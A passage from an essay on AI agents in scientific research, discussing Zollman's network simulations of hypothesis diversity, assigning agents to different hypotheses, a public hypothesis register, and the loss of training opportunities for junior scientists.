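Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) adds that sharing results too widely can also do harm. In his simulations, each scientist starts with a belief about how well each of two methods works. Each uses the method that looks better to them, then updates their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everybody hears from everybody, a run of unlucky results can lead them all to abandon the better method, and then nobody finds out that it was better. In a less connected community, some scientists don't hear about those results and keep using the method. Such a community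 takes longer to agree but more often settles on the better method.

Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study was wrong, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren didn't revive the idea until the 1980s.

The disagreement should eventually end. Zollman found that a community can take too long to agree if its members are both stubborn and poorly connected. In 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed that limiting communication helps only under certain conditions, mainly when the problem is hard and there are few researchers. Those conditions are common at the edge of a field. The risk of abandoning a good idea is probably greatest when all the agents read the same record of dead ends, because one weak test could then stop them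 all from trying it.

### Assigning variety

The best reply to these worries is that people can assign agents to different hypotheses. A university can't easily order four professors to work on an explanation they think is wrong, but an agent's owner can give four agents the nitrogen hypothesis and forbid them to switch for a week. The owner can also stop the teams from seeing each other's early results. Wen and colleagues' agents did better when each had a different starting point. In principle, agents could therefore divide up work better than people do.

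This works well for the agronomist's two explanations because she already knows what they are. But someone has to write the list, and if a model does, Bisht and colleagues' results suggest that ten entries might amount to about three ideas. She could add ideas of her own from talking to farmers or noticing something odd in the field, but she will have fewer of these if she no longer runs trials.

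Having the agents in one laboratory test different kinds of hypotheses also doesn't diversify the field, because a hundred laboratories that use similar models to write their lists of hypotheses may all end up with much the same list. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register where agents would have to record each hypothesis before testing it. They intend it mainly to prevent selective reporting and to provide training data, but a funder could also use it to see, for example, that eighty laboratories are studying water and none is studying fungi. The register would have to show who is testing what without leading everyone to accept the first negative result.

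### Who will judge the results later?

Hao and colleagues found that junior scientists mostly run experiments and analyse data at first, then take on more of the ideas and writing before they lead their own projects. Papers that used AI averaged 1.99 junior authors, compared with 2.89 for other papers. Some AI projects may just need fewer people. But if teams that use AI keep including fewer junior scientists as agents take over more of the routine work, beginners will have fewer places to learn.

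A laboratory that stops training beginners may see no drop in quality for years, because senior researchers who learned by running tests can supervise agents for decades. By the time quality drops, few people may be left who can teach the skill. Heidari and Mohseni make retained skill a condition for delegation partly for this reason.

People can sometimes learn to judge work they have never done. In 2006 Harry Collins, the sociologist who had studied the laser builders, answered questions about gravitational waves so well that most of the physicists who judged his answers couldn't tell them from a specialist's. He had never worked as a physicist, but he had spent years talking to physicists. So researchers may not need to run every kind of test themselves, but they probably need to learn from people who have, which would get harder with each generation that delegates testing.

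Heidari and Mohseni's rule that students first learn core skills without AI would be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. These participants were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning Trio. Students have more reason to learn, but they also have deadlines that could tempt them to use AI.

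Warning people about AI's mistakes doesn't seem to be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. He suggests that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting AI, and that hospitals measure how well doctors perform with and without it. A laboratory could do the same by asking researchers to interpret a few results each month before seeing the agent's conclusions.

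Delegated search could even improve this training. A doctoral student who runs her own field trials might see only four or five harvests, while an agent can run hundreds of experiments in a night. Her supervisor could give her fifty of them, some with planted errors such as a leaked test set or a control that didn't work, and ask her which results she would believe and why. An AI coach could question her about the ones she got wrong. The tutoring trials suggest that this kind of practice can work, but none of them taught people to judge research. Somebody also has to choose the cases and know the right answers, so laboratories should assemble these collections while they still have people who learned by running the tests themselves.
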